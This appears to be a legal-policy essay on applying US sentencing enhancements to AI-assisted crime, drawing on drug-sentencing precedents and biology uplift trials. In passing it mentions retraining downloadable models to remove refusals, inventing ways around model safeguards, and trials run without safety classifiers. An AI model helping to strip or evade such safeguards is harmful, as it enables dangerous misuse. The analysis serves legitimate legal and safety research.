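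The Commission proposed two places to put this definition.

| | Rule in force | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Five Chapter Two guidelines | New section 3C1.5 in Chapter Three | The same five guidelines |
| Crimes covered | Mainly fraud, tax crimes and money laundering | Almost any | Mainly fraud, tax crimes and money laundering |
| Complexity needed | "Especially" complex or intricate (no "especially" for laundering) | More than typical | More than typical |
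| Technology | Not mentioned | Advanced or emerging | Advanced or emerging |
| Defendant must have intended the sophisticated conduct | Yes, for fraud | Left open | Yes, for fraud |

Sentencing Matters Substack, a newsletter, described the definition as narrower but noted that moving it to Chapter Three could make the enhancement apply more broadly. The definition itself may not have been narrower, because about half of all frauds are literally more complex than the typical one, while far fewer are "especially" complex. The bracketed phrases would have protected people who used ordinary technology in ordinary ways, but other defendants might have been more likely to receive the enhancement under the new test.

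Option 1 would also have required judges to identify the typical version of every federal crime. That is possible for credit card fraud, which judges see often, but much harder for an attempt to make a biological weapon, because there are so few cases. The Commission recognized part of this difficulty when it asked whether the base offense levels already assume typical conduct, whether some crimes should be exempt, and whether judges would need guidance on how complex a typical offense is.

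The wording about users is awkward to apply to chatbots. Suppose a defendant types a plain request for a program that steals passwords. The defense would say that this use was routine because everyday users type requests. The prosecutor would reply that everyday users don't ask for stolen passwords. But accepting that reply would make every crime committed with a chatbot an unusual use of it, so the wording would no longer limit anything. The stronger reading is that the wording concerns how the defendant operated the system. Retraining a downloadable model to remove its refusals would then count as unusual use, while typing a request would not.

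To apply either phrase, a judge would need to know how ordinary people use AI. The judge could learn this from surveys and usage records, but not from an uplift trial, because researchers tell participants which tool to use and what to do with it.

### Objections from defense lawyers

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) objected to the whole approach in its *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026). It argued that without an agreed account of how people typically commit a given fraud, the comparison is subjective and similar defendants will get different sentences. It also feared that defendants would in practice have to prove that their conduct was typical, using data that would probably be inadequate or "largely anecdotal". Telemarketers, for example, might need to show that many telemarketing schemes already spread their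 offices across several jurisdictions.

This objection also applies to the current rule, since "especially complex" needs a baseline as much as "more complex than typical" does. But the current rule's baseline can be less precise, because a judge can recognize an extreme case without knowing exactly how complex a typical one is. Under a rule that starts just above typical, the outcome would depend on exactly where that baseline is set.

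NACDL also doubted that judges could tell which technologies are emerging. It noted that the average federal judge was about 68 in 2024, while the median defendant sentenced to prison was 35, and that new uses of technology appear too quickly for any benchmark to last. The age gap is weak evidence, because judges regularly decide technical questions with help from experts. The speed of change is a better argument, because a use of AI that was unusual when the defendant committed the crime may be routine by sentencing. The Commission's draft did not specify which date mattered.

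The association's third argument was that unusual use of technology shows creativity, which is different from culpability. A person who steals $10,000 with a clever program has the same intent as one who steals it with a forged check. The argument seems right about cleverness but is less convincing about concealment, because someone who spends months building false accounts has had many chances to stop, and the victims may be less likely to recover their money.

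NACDL thought the penalty was already too harsh at low offense levels. Its example was a first offender at level 6, who faces zero to six months and can receive probation. A finding of sophisticated means raises that person to the enhancement's minimum of level 12, where the range is 10 to 16 months and a sentence without prison is unlikely. The association wanted the Commission to reserve the enhancement for exceptional cases. It also wanted Congress to define sophisticated versions of particular crimes, so that a jury would decide whether a crime was sophisticated.

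The Washington Legal Foundation was more supportive, giving the definition "two cheers" for emphasizing scale and difficulty of detection, which can both increase expected harm. But the test was still about complexity, because the Commission wrote only that offenders "often" use sophisticated means for those purposes. A prosecutor would not have had to prove that the conduct increased the scale of the crime or made it harder to detect.

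### The vote, and other rules about technology

The Commission adopted neither option when it voted on April 16, 2026. Bishop (2026) reported in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* that it had only five voting members at the time, with two seats empty, so two opponents could have blocked the proposal, which needed four votes. Bishop describes the rejected proposal as eliminating the enhancement, but Option 1 would have moved it to Chapter Three and Option 2 would have kept it where it was. The old definition, which includes the phrase "especially complex", remains in force.

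The U.S. Sentencing Commission could return to the subject without adopting a new priority for it, because its plans for the current cycle already include resolving disagreements between circuits and responding to developments in case law. Rulings such as Guldi could give it a reason to do so.

According to Bishop, the Commission also floated increases for all offenses involving drones at the April meeting, as Congress had ordered. These increases would apply a use test to one technology across many crimes, much like the rule the Department requested for AI. Congress could order a use test for AI too, whatever the Commission thinks of the evidence.

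The Guidelines already contain narrower provisions that depend on whether the offender used a computer. In its questions to the public, the U.S. Sentencing Commission listed 13 that raise the offense level for using a computer or an online service, nearly all of them in guidelines for sexual and drug offenses. One applies to possessing or sharing sexual images of children. The Commission found in a 2021 report that more than 95 percent of people sentenced for such offenses received that increase. An increase that nearly every offender receives cannot distinguish the worst offenders from the rest, and Italy may face the same problem with AI in market manipulation. In 2026, the Commission deleted another of the 13, for posting certain people's private details online, along with other unused provisions.

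### Special skill

The second enhancement, section 3B1.3, is in Chapter Three and can apply to almost any crime. It adds two levels if the defendant used a special skill in a way that "significantly facilitated" the crime or its concealment. The skill must be one that members of the general public lack and that usually requires substantial education, training or licensing. The commentary gives pilots, lawyers, doctors, accountants, chemists and demolition experts as examples.

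The same section covers defendants who abused a position of trust, such as a bank officer who steals from customers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments* shows that judges applied the section in 1,077 of 61,239 cases in fiscal 2025, or 1.8 percent. The Commission records all of these under abuse of trust, with no separate count for special skill, so there were at most 1,077 special-skill cases.

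A special skill only "usually" requires education and licensing, so people who taught themselves can also qualify. In *United States v. Petersen* (1996), the Ninth Circuit upheld the increase for a hacker who had broken into the computers of credit-reporting, telephone and finance companies. He had no professional license, but his abilities far exceeded those of an ordinary user. The court cautioned that computer skills had to be particularly sophisticated before they resembled those of a pilot or a doctor.

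That caution led two appeals courts to reverse special-skill enhancements. The defendant in *United States v. Godman* (2000) counterfeited money with a scanner, a color printer and ordinary desktop-publishing software. The Sixth Circuit held that this did not require a special skill, because an average person could buy the software, experiment for a short time and follow the instructions. In *United States v. Lee* (2002), a man copied the Honolulu Marathon's website and used the copy to take money from runners in Japan who wanted to enter the race. The Ninth Circuit decided that building such a site was not comparable to what Petersen had done.

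Courts have continued to uphold the increase for skills that took real practice. The First Circuit did so in *United States v. Prochner* (2005), where the defendant had hacked into websites to get credit card numbers. In *United States v. Reichert* (2014), the Sixth Circuit upheld it for a self-taught man who altered video game consoles to run pirated games.

The evidence in these cases again concerned what the particular defendant did, how the defendant had learned to do it, and how hard it would be for someone else. Judges relied on their own knowledge of computers for the last point. Nobody tested how many people in a sample of ordinary people could print a passable banknote with desktop-publishing software. Such an experiment would have closely resembled an uplift trial and directly tested the Sixth Circuit's assumption in Godman.

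Godman is also the closest precedent for a defendant who relies on a chatbot. The defendant in that case avoided the enhancement because software had made counterfeiting easier for people without a printer's training. The more a tool does for its user, the weaker the argument that the user had a special skill. An AI system that can supply almost any technical skill weakens that argument more than desktop publishing did.

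### A novice and an expert

Two hypothetical defendants each steal $400,000 from a company by using a program to capture the password to its bank account and then wiring the money out. Both plead guilty to wire fraud and have the same minor criminal record as the defendants in the earlier examples.

A novice who has never written a program asks a chatbot for one that captures passwords. He pastes error messages back into the chat until the program works, and follows the chatbot's advice on getting an employee to open it. An expert who has written software for 15 years could have built the same program in four days without the chatbot. With it, he finishes in one day, because the chatbot writes the routine parts while he designs the rest and corrects its mistakes.

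Special skill is the easier question. The expert used a skill that the public lacks to choose the design and fix the code, while the novice has no such skill. A prosecutor might argue that getting a chatbot to help with a crime is itself a skill. That could be true of the few people who invent new ways around a model's safeguards, but a person who copies a method from an online forum is more like the man with the desktop-publishing software.

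The novice can still qualify if he spends a year with the chatbot as a tutor and learns to write such programs himself, because he then has a self-taught skill like Reichert's. The enhancement can therefore apply when a person learns the skill from AI, but probably not when he has AI do the work for him, even if the resulting attack is the same.

The sophisticated means enhancement is harder to apply because the law has not settled whether to measure the complexity of the finished scheme or of the defendant's own actions. A judge who looks at the scheme might find that a program which hides itself and sends out passwords is especially intricate, and that the novice caused it by asking a chatbot for it, much as if the novice had hired a programmer. A judge who looks at what the novice did would see a few days of typing. The commentary refers to "offense conduct", which fits the second view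 slightly better. A hired programmer's work is also conduct that a defendant can cause, but it is less clear that a chatbot's output is anyone's conduct.

The novice can also rely on the word "intentionally". If the program erased its own traces without his knowledge, he intended the theft but not the concealment. To show that he did intend it, the prosecutor would look in the chat log for a request to avoid detection.

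The expert has fewer defenses because he understood every part of the program and, if it was especially intricate, made it so on purpose. His best argument is that the program may not be especially complex if thieves commonly use ones like it.

The table assumes that the program was complex enough to count as sophisticated means. Both defendants start at offense level 7, gain 12 levels for the loss, and lose three for pleading guilty.

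| | Sophisticated means | Special skill | Total level | Range in category I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, if the judge looks at his own effort | 0 | 0 | 16 | 21–27 months |
| Novice, if the judge looks at the finished program | +2 | 0 | 18 | 27–33 months |
| Expert with the chatbot | +2 | +2 | 20 | 33–41 months |
| Expert without the chatbot | +2 | +2 | 20 | 33–41 months |

The expert might get one of his increases removed. A judge cannot add levels for special skill if the base offense level or a specific offense characteristic already accounts for that skill, and the expert's lawyer would argue that the program was sophisticated only because his client was skilled. The rejected Option 1 would have barred the sophisticated-means increase if it was based only on the conduct behind the special-skill increase. Under that rule, the ringleader in VonCannon's analysis of the Hong Kong fraud,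 who received both increases, might have received only one.

Even so, the enhancements penalize the expert more, although AI added more danger in the novice's case. The novice could not have carried out this theft without the chatbot, while the expert used it to save three days. The bottom of the expert's range is six to twelve months higher than the novice's, and it would be the same if he had not used AI.

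That difference may be justified on other grounds. An expert who uses professional training to commit a crime may deserve more blame and can probably commit the next one without help. But these are reasons to punish skill, and they don't support a longer sentence for using AI.

### What an uplift study could add

Suppose researchers asked beginners and professional programmers to capture a password on a practice network, and let a random half of each group use AI. The success rates below are invented.

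| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 30% |
| Professionals | 60% | 66% |

Each row shows the uplift from AI, which multiplies the beginners' success rate by 15 and the professionals' by 1.1. For the special-skill enhancement, though, a judge needs to compare the figures in each column, because the question is whether the defendant's skill significantly facilitated the crime. Without AI, professionals succeed 30 times as often as beginners, and with AI just over twice as often. The expert had AI, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and it still supports the enhancement.

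If a better model raised the beginners' rate to 64 percent and left the professionals at 66, the expert's lawyer could argue that the client's training had made almost no difference. A study of beginners alone could not show this, since it would have no professionals to compare them with. Strong uplift among beginners can therefore be evidence for the defense, because it suggests that the public can now do what once took years of training and that the training no longer helps much.

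The defense could use the same result to dispute sophisticated means. If 30 percent of beginners can complete the attack in a few days with a public chatbot, it is harder to call the novice's conduct especially intricate. The prosecutor could answer that the program was intricate, however easily the novice got it. The argument then returns to whether the rule covers the complexity of the program or only that of the defendant's own conduct. An uplift evaluation can't settle that question of legal interpretation.

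An uplift trial also would not show what a typical fraud looks like, because researchers design the task and real offenders may do something simpler. The U.S. Sentencing Commission is better placed to find out. It received 66,662 cases in fiscal 2025, and its staff could read a sample of the fraud files and record how the offenders worked, including whether they used AI. That would answer part of the defense lawyers' complaint about the missing baseline, though it would leave out offenders who were never caught.

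An uplift study would help the prosecution more directly if the rule required an increase in scale or in the difficulty of detection, which the Commission's draft only mentioned. Such a study could measure, with and without AI, how many convincing messages people produce in a week or how often a security team notices their attacks. Under the present rules, no enhancement fits good evidence that AI made the novice's theft possible, so a prosecutor would do better to offer that evidence as a reason for a variance.

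## How sentencing law has used scientific evidence of danger before

Congress and the Sentencing Commission have lengthened sentences for purer methamphetamine and for using a computer to trade sexual images of children, on the theory that each made the offender or the crime worse. Some judges have also heard scientists testify about how harmful a drug is. These are the closest precedents for using uplift studies at sentencing.

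### Methamphetamine purity

A methamphetamine sentence depends largely on weight. A court can weigh the whole mixture, including whatever a dealer added, or only the pure drug in it. When Congress set mandatory minimum sentences for methamphetamine in 1988, it made one gram of the pure drug count as much as ten grams of mixture. The drug-trafficking guideline uses the same ratio, and the judge applies whichever measure gives the higher offense level.

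Drug purity was supposed to indicate a dealer's rank. Dealers tend to dilute a drug as they pass it down the chain, so someone caught with a very pure supply was probably near the top. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, average purity was seldom above 50 percent in 1988, so purity could differ widely between dealers.

Methamphetamine purity no longer varies enough for a judge to tell a supplier from an employee. Methamphetamine that tests below 90 percent is now rare. The Commission found that high-level suppliers had drugs averaging 95.2 percent purity, while employees of drug organizations had drugs averaging 93.3 percent. Low-ranking couriers, who carry drugs for other people, made up 31.3 percent of those sentenced for pure methamphetamine, which is punished more harshly, but only 13.5 percent of those sentenced for mixture.

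The length of a methamphetamine sentence now depends heavily on whether a laboratory tested the drugs. Suppose two people each have a 100-gram bag of methamphetamine that is 95 percent pure. If nobody tests the first bag, the judge will usually treat it as a mixture, which gives a base offense level of 24 and a range of 51–63 months in criminal history category I. If a test shows that the second bag contains 95 grams of pure methamphetamine, the level is 30 and the range is 97–121 months. Both ranges are before any adjustments or mandatory minimums. Filter's *Feds Seek Public Comment on Meth Sentencing, Untouched for Decades* reports that testing rates vary widely across the country and are higher in border districts. The higher rates there may also help explain the number of couriers in the harsher category, if the police catch many of them near the border.

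Purity still affects harm, because a purer kilogram contains more doses. But if nearly every kilogram is pure, purity no longer helps a judge decide which dealer deserves a harsher sentence, though it can still inform the general penalty for methamphetamine.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed two ways to fix the guideline. The first would have ended the purity distinction and used one scale for all methamphetamine, and the Commission offered four versions of that scale. The highest base offense level would have required 45 kilograms under the most lenient version and 4.5 kilograms under the harshest. The second would have started everyone at a level between the two current ones and moved people up or down according to other facts about the offense. Members of the public who agreed that purity was no longer a useful measure disagreed just as widely about what should replace it. Laboratory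 results could show that the old distinction was useless, but they could not show whether everyone should get the lower penalty, the higher one or something in between.

The Commission chose none of these. The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) on April 16 records votes for seven amendments and no motion on methamphetamine purity. Filter notes that the Commission also did not vote on a proposal in the previous year's cycle, and the priorities it adopted in August 2026 do not mention methamphetamine. The ten-to-one ratio therefore remains, although the Commission's own research undermined the ratio's original rationale in 2024. Even a new guideline would have left the mandatory minimums in place, because only Congress can change those.

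### Using a computer to trade abuse images

In 1995 Congress ordered the Commission to add at least two offense levels when someone used a computer to trade sexual images of children. The House committee behind the bill reasoned that computers let offenders reach an almost unlimited audience, made offenders harder to investigate, and made children more likely to see the images. The Justice Department gave similar reasons when it requested a sentencing enhancement for using AI in 2024.

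The committee was right about computers, but within about 15 years almost every offender was using one. In *United States v. Dorvee* (2010), the Second Circuit cited figures showing that 97.2 percent of people sentenced under the guideline in 2009 had used a computer. The share was still above 95 percent in the Commission's 2021 report.

An increase that 97 percent of offenders receive works almost like a higher base offense level, with a reduction for the few who used the mail. Those few may just be older or less used to computers, rather than less dangerous.

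Dorvee had no earlier convictions and had never had contact with an actual child, although he had exchanged messages with undercover officers who posed as boys. Increases for his use of a computer, the number and content of the images, and other factors pushed his guideline range past the 20-year statutory maximum. The trial judge sentenced him to 233 months. The Second Circuit set the sentence aside and warned that the guideline could produce unreasonable results unless judges applied it with great care. Several of the increases applied to nearly every offender, so a typical first offender could end up close to the maximum, which left little room for longer sentences for the worst offenders. The court calculated that an adult who persuaded a 12-year-old to cross state lines and repeatedly had sex with the child could face a lower range of 151 to 188 months.

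The Commission had doubted the computer increase from the start. In a 1996 report to Congress, it observed that people used computers in very different ways and that the increase did not distinguish commercial distributors from ordinary users. In 2012 it told Congress that this and several other increases had become outdated and asked for authority to revise the ones Congress had ordered, but the computer increase is still in force.

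Many judges no longer follow the guideline as a whole. Collier (2012), in *United States v. Kamper*, cites statistics showing that more than 60 percent of these offenders received sentences outside the range. But the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Bistline* (2012) that a judge who disagrees with a guideline containing Congress's own judgments must seriously answer those judgments, and that the trial judge had not.

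A sentencing enhancement for using AI could fail in the same way even if the studies behind it were sound. A study might correctly find that chatbots double a fraudster's takings, and the finding might stay true for years. But once nearly all fraudsters use chatbots, the finding is relevant to the penalty for fraud in general rather than to an enhancement for using AI.

### The MDMA hearing

In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court gave defendants a way to challenge the science behind a guideline. The guideline treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. *Federal Sentencing Guidelines' Treatment of MDMA* (2014) recounts that the Commission had told Congress in 1995, 1997 and 2002 that this ratio was disproportionate to the harm the two drugs did. The Court held that a judge who disagreed with the guideline's policy could vary from it, even in an ordinary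 case. Two years later, in *Spears v. United States*, it added that a judge who rejected the ratio could substitute another.

Sean McCarthy used these rulings to challenge the guideline for MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy. The Guidelines compared drugs by converting each into an equivalent weight of marijuana. In 2001 the Commission, which Congress had ordered to raise the penalties for MDMA, increased the equivalent of one gram from 35 grams of marijuana to 500. A gram of powder cocaine counted as 200 grams, and a gram of heroin as 1,000. The Commission ranked MDMA above cocaine because it believed that MDMA damaged nerve cells and cocaine did not, that sellers marketed MDMA more aggressively to young people, and that MDMA was a hallucinogen as well as a stimulant.

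Judge William Pauley heard evidence for two days in December 2010. Valerie Curran and Dr. Halpern testified for McCarthy, and Drs. Parrott and Hanson for the government. Curran, a psychopharmacologist at University College London, criticized the research the Commission had used, according to the transcript of *United States of America v. Sean McCarthy, Larry Warren Hough* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2010). Much of that research came from monkeys and rats that received 5 milligrams per kilogram twice a day for four days, equivalent by weight to 700 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram person. Curran said that 95 percent of users took about 100 milligrams once or twice a month. She compared the extrapolation to making a young person drink a bottle of whiskey a day and drawing conclusions about students who have a few drinks.

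Curran also explained that scientists doing the newer research could give volunteers single doses in a laboratory but could not randomly assign people to take an illegal drug every week for a year. To study long-term effects, they had to compare users with nonusers, and the two groups might have differed before any drug use. Uplift researchers are less constrained because they can lawfully assign people to use a chatbot, although they cannot have them commit a real crime with it.

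Pauley ruled in May 2011 that a gram of MDMA should count as 200 grams of marijuana, the same as a gram of cocaine. The experts disagreed about nerve damage, so he found the Commission's first reason weakened but not disproved. He accepted that sellers aimed MDMA at young people and found the point about hallucinations largely irrelevant. His main criticism was that the Commission's "selective and incomplete" analysis ignored the ways cocaine was worse. Courthouse News reports that he cited federal data attributing 29.4 percent of drug-related emergency visits to cocaine and 0.7 percent to MDMA.

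The evidence discredited the figure of 500 more clearly than it supported any replacement. Pauley chose 200, the existing figure for cocaine, although much of the evidence suggested that MDMA was less harmful than cocaine. He acknowledged in a footnote that a later case might justify a lower figure, but he declined to go back to 35, or to treat MDMA like marijuana as McCarthy wanted. McCarthy received 26 months instead of the 63 to 78 that the guideline recommended, according to *Court Rejects Harsh Federal Drug Sentencing Guideline as Scientifically Unjustified*, a press release from the ACLU, which represented him.

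### Whether other judges followed

The results were mixed. In January 2012, Judge Kimba Wood of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, also adopted a ratio of 200 in *United States v. Qayyem*. She reviewed much of the research herself but relied heavily on Pauley's findings. She noted that cocaine was about 16 times as likely as MDMA to put someone in the hospital, even after accounting for cocaine's larger number of users.

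Before Pauley ruled, a judge in Seattle had read the McCarthy transcript "with great interest", as he said in *US v. Phan* (2011). The ACLU counted him among the judges who had rejected the guideline, but Collier, citing the hearing transcript, writes that he never chose a ratio, because the prosecution and defense agreed on the sentence.

Collier, the chief federal trial judge in eastern Tennessee, refused to follow Pauley. He read all 400 pages of the transcript and agreed that the scientific support for a ratio of 500 had "eroded significantly". But he thought the Commission should choose any new ratio, because it had professional researchers and could consult doctors, police and the public. Federal law provided for 677 trial judgeships, and he worried that the country could end up with 677 ratios. He also believed that deciding which drug was worse required value judgments that can't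 be settled by experiment, such as how to weigh a rare death against a common addiction.

The Sixth Circuit held that Collier had misunderstood his authority. In *USA v. Kamper et al*, Moore (2014) explained that the Supreme Court had already considered the worries about expertise and inconsistency and still allowed policy disagreements. A judge may keep the Commission's ratio but must "confront the merits" of a scientific argument against it. The court left Kamper's 144-month sentence in place because Collier had made clear he would have imposed it regardless. It applied the same rule in a later crack cocaine case, described in Criminal Legal News' *Sixth Circuit*.

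Other judges considered the argument and were not persuaded. In *USA v. Sythong Thannavong* (2013), the trial judge declined to adopt a ratio of 200 and focused on the large quantities of drugs involved. Moore also cites Commission data showing that only 27.9 percent of MDMA sentences in 2012 fell within the guideline range. That figure doesn't show how many judges rejected the ratio, because judges go below the range for other reasons, such as a defendant's cooperation with prosecutors. The Commission has kept the ratio at 500.

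Both sides could use this line of cases in a dispute over AI. If the Commission adopted an AI enhancement, a defendant could present uplift studies to argue that the enhancement rested on bad evidence, and a judge in the Sixth Circuit would have to answer the argument. A prosecutor could use the cases to seek a longer sentence. Moore cites an earlier decision that let a judge reject the range for illegal reentry into the country because it was too low, so a judge might also decide that the fraud guideline is too lenient toward a class of AI-assisted frauds.

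### Synthetic drugs

New synthetic drugs forced judges to hear scientists more often. When the Guidelines didn't list a drug, the judge had to compare chemical structure, effects on the nervous system and potency to find the listed drug that was "most closely related".

Thomas Malone and Drew Green sold at least 1,400 kilograms of AM-2201, a synthetic drug that imitates marijuana. *United States of America v. Thomas William Malone, Jr* (Higginbotham, 2015) describes a day-long hearing with one expert on each side. The government's expert, Jordan Trecki, argued that the closest listed drug was THC, the main active ingredient in marijuana. Laboratory studies showed that AM-2201 and THC bound to and activated the same receptor, and rats trained to recognize one could not tell it from the other. The defense expert, Nicholas Cozzi, objected to relying on animal studies and to combining studies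 that were individually inconclusive. He thought the closest drug was marijuana, because people consumed AM-2201 in the same way and for the same effect.

The choice made a large difference because a gram of THC counted as 167 grams of marijuana. The judge chose THC, so the 1,400 kilograms counted as 233,800 kilograms of marijuana, which put both men at the highest base offense level. Each received 117 months after a reduction for cooperating. The Fifth Circuit affirmed, finding the studies reliable enough for a sentencing hearing, where the standard is lower than at trial.

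Both experts had agreed that the figure of 167 had no scientific basis, but the Fifth Circuit held that the judge could use it anyway. It reasoned that sentencing hearings would become "unmanageable" if judges had to check the evidence behind every part of the Guidelines. The hearing had examined the resemblance between two chemicals in detail, but the judge then used a multiplier that nobody could explain. Judge Donald Middlebrooks in Florida asked the experts at one of his own hearings where 167 came from, and then telephoned the Commission, but nobody gave him a reason. He thought the ratio should be about 7, because marijuana was on average about 14 percent THC.

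Experts could also disagree about the first step. Speaking for federal public defenders, Beardslee (2012) told the Commission in *Statement of Penny Beardslee* that experts in cases about BZP, a stimulant, had reached "no unified scientific view" about which listed drug it resembled. The Commission settled that question by giving BZP its own entry. In 2018 it did the same for synthetic cannabinoids, the class that includes AM-2201, and kept the ratio of 167.

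### General facts and facts about one case

Lawyers distinguish adjudicative facts from legislative facts, terms that the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis introduced in 1942. Adjudicative facts are about what the people in the case did, when, how and with what intention. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that help courts and legislatures decide what a rule should be. For example, the purity of one defendant's methamphetamine is an adjudicative fact, but whether purer drugs generally come from more senior dealers is a legislative one.

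| Rule | General claim behind it | What the judge finds in each case |
|---|---|---|
| More levels for pure methamphetamine | Purer drugs come from more senior dealers | How pure the drugs were |
| Two levels for using a computer | Computers spread images further and hinder detection | Whether the defendant used one |
| MDMA counts as 500 | MDMA is more harmful than cocaine | How much MDMA the defendant sold |
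| A use test for AI | AI makes most crimes committed with it more dangerous | Whether the defendant used AI |

An uplift study is mainly evidence for the middle column. It measures what happened to participants who had nothing to do with the defendant, and if it is sound in one case, it is equally sound in the next. That is why Wood could rely on findings from McCarthy's hearing when sentencing Qayyem, but could not have relied on the weight of McCarthy's pills.

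An effect test, like the one in Monaco's speech, would require the judge to decide whether AI had made this particular crime more dangerous, with the uplift study as part of the evidence about one person. The synthetic drug cases show that courts can decide general scientific questions in individual cases. Whether AM-2201 resembles THC has the same answer for every seller, but appeals courts treat the answer as a finding of fact and defer to the trial judge's view of the experts. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chemical, and an appeals court could affirm both.

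A finding about an AI model is harder to apply from one defendant to another than a finding about a drug. AM-2201 binds to the same receptor whoever sold it, but the help a person gets from a chatbot depends on what that person already knows and asks for. A finding about a model also goes out of date sooner. The science behind the MDMA ratio took about a decade to become seriously outdated, while AI developers often replace their models within months.

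### The case for a crude rule

McCarthy's hearing took two days and four experts to help decide one sentence. Few courts could do that for every defendant who had used a chatbot, and many defendants could not pay for an expert. A rule that adds two levels for any use of AI would take little time or money to apply, and every judge would add the same amount. Both the rule and hearings would sometimes be wrong, but people could predict the rule's errors.

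This is a good argument for having general rules about danger, and Collier was right that the Commission is better equipped than a single judge to write them. It is a weaker defense of a rule whose factual basis no longer holds. The purity rule is supposed to make sentences uniform, but the same drugs get different sentences depending on whether someone tested them. The guideline for abuse images is detailed and easy to calculate, yet most sentences fall outside its range. Once judges stop believing that a rule measures anything, some keep applying it and others don't, so the disparities return.

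The new rule for chemical relatives of fentanyl is a compromise that presumes danger but lets the defendant prove an exception. Most cases then need no scientist, but in the rest the defendant has to find and pay for the expert. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, points out that poor defendants must persuade the court to fund an expert before the expert has done the work, and that the law caps the fees. A similar presumption for AI would be even harder to rebut. A chemist can test a sample of the drug, but a defendant in an AI case would have to show what would have happened without the chatbot, possibly after the developer had withdrawn the model.

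Crude rules also need someone to check whether they still work. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) has now adopted another crude rule, a sentence increase for crimes involving drones, which will take effect on March 15, 2027, unless Congress intervenes. If the Commission wrote an AI enhancement, it could record how often judges applied it to each type of crime and commit in advance to reconsidering it for any crime in which, say, more than half of offenders received it. The Commission already collects the sentencing records it would need. But it also had good data on methamphetamine and abuse images, and both old rules stayed in force long after the data had shown the problem.

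## What the biology trials found

Experts at a court hearing on AI like the one on MDMA could discuss some careful biology experiments. Researchers have run controlled trials of whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, two of which included laboratory work. Prosecutions for making biological weapons are rare, so these trials matter to courts mainly because they show how much certainty such experiments can provide.

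### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The trial was the largest and longest of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

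A computer program randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teaching, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. The internet-only group could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them.

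The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio | Chance of a result this favorable to AI if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 76% |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 6% |
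| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 2.5% |

The main outcome shows no sign that AI helped, but only nine people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

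Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. At the success rate that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It would therefore probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate from AI.

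AI may have helped participants grow cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The result for all participants narrowly misses the usual one-in-20 standard for statistical significance, while the result for regular attenders meets it but not the stricter one-in-200 standard. Counting only regular attenders also weakens the random assignment, because the people who kept coming with AI may differ from those who kept coming without it. The researchers also tested several tasks, which made it more likely that one would look promising by luck.

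After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all.

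For the three central tasks together, the raw counts give a risk ratio of 0.79, but the same statistical model gives 1.32 because it also uses participants' performance on the other tasks. Lawyers on opposite sides could therefore cite opposite results from one paper. The researchers chose the raw comparison before they saw any data and the model afterwards, but the model uses much more of the evidence.

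The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The estimated probability that AI helped people advance ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the tasks. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 12, so partial progress is some evidence of added danger. But an unfinished virus doesn't harm anyone, and few people in either group completed the hardest tasks.

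Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to check whether AI helped some people more than others. The researchers found no sign that its effect on that task depended on earlier experience with biology or chatbots. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt some tasks separately, so the success rates don't measure how often someone would succeed if they had to obtain everything and do the whole job alone.

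### The computer-based trial

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in a trial done entirely on computers. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions about viruses to programming tasks. They had up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI.

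The researchers' summary describes the novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The accuracy figures imply a risk ratio of about 3.5, so the phrase overstates the result.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2 percent, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Almost 90 percent of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

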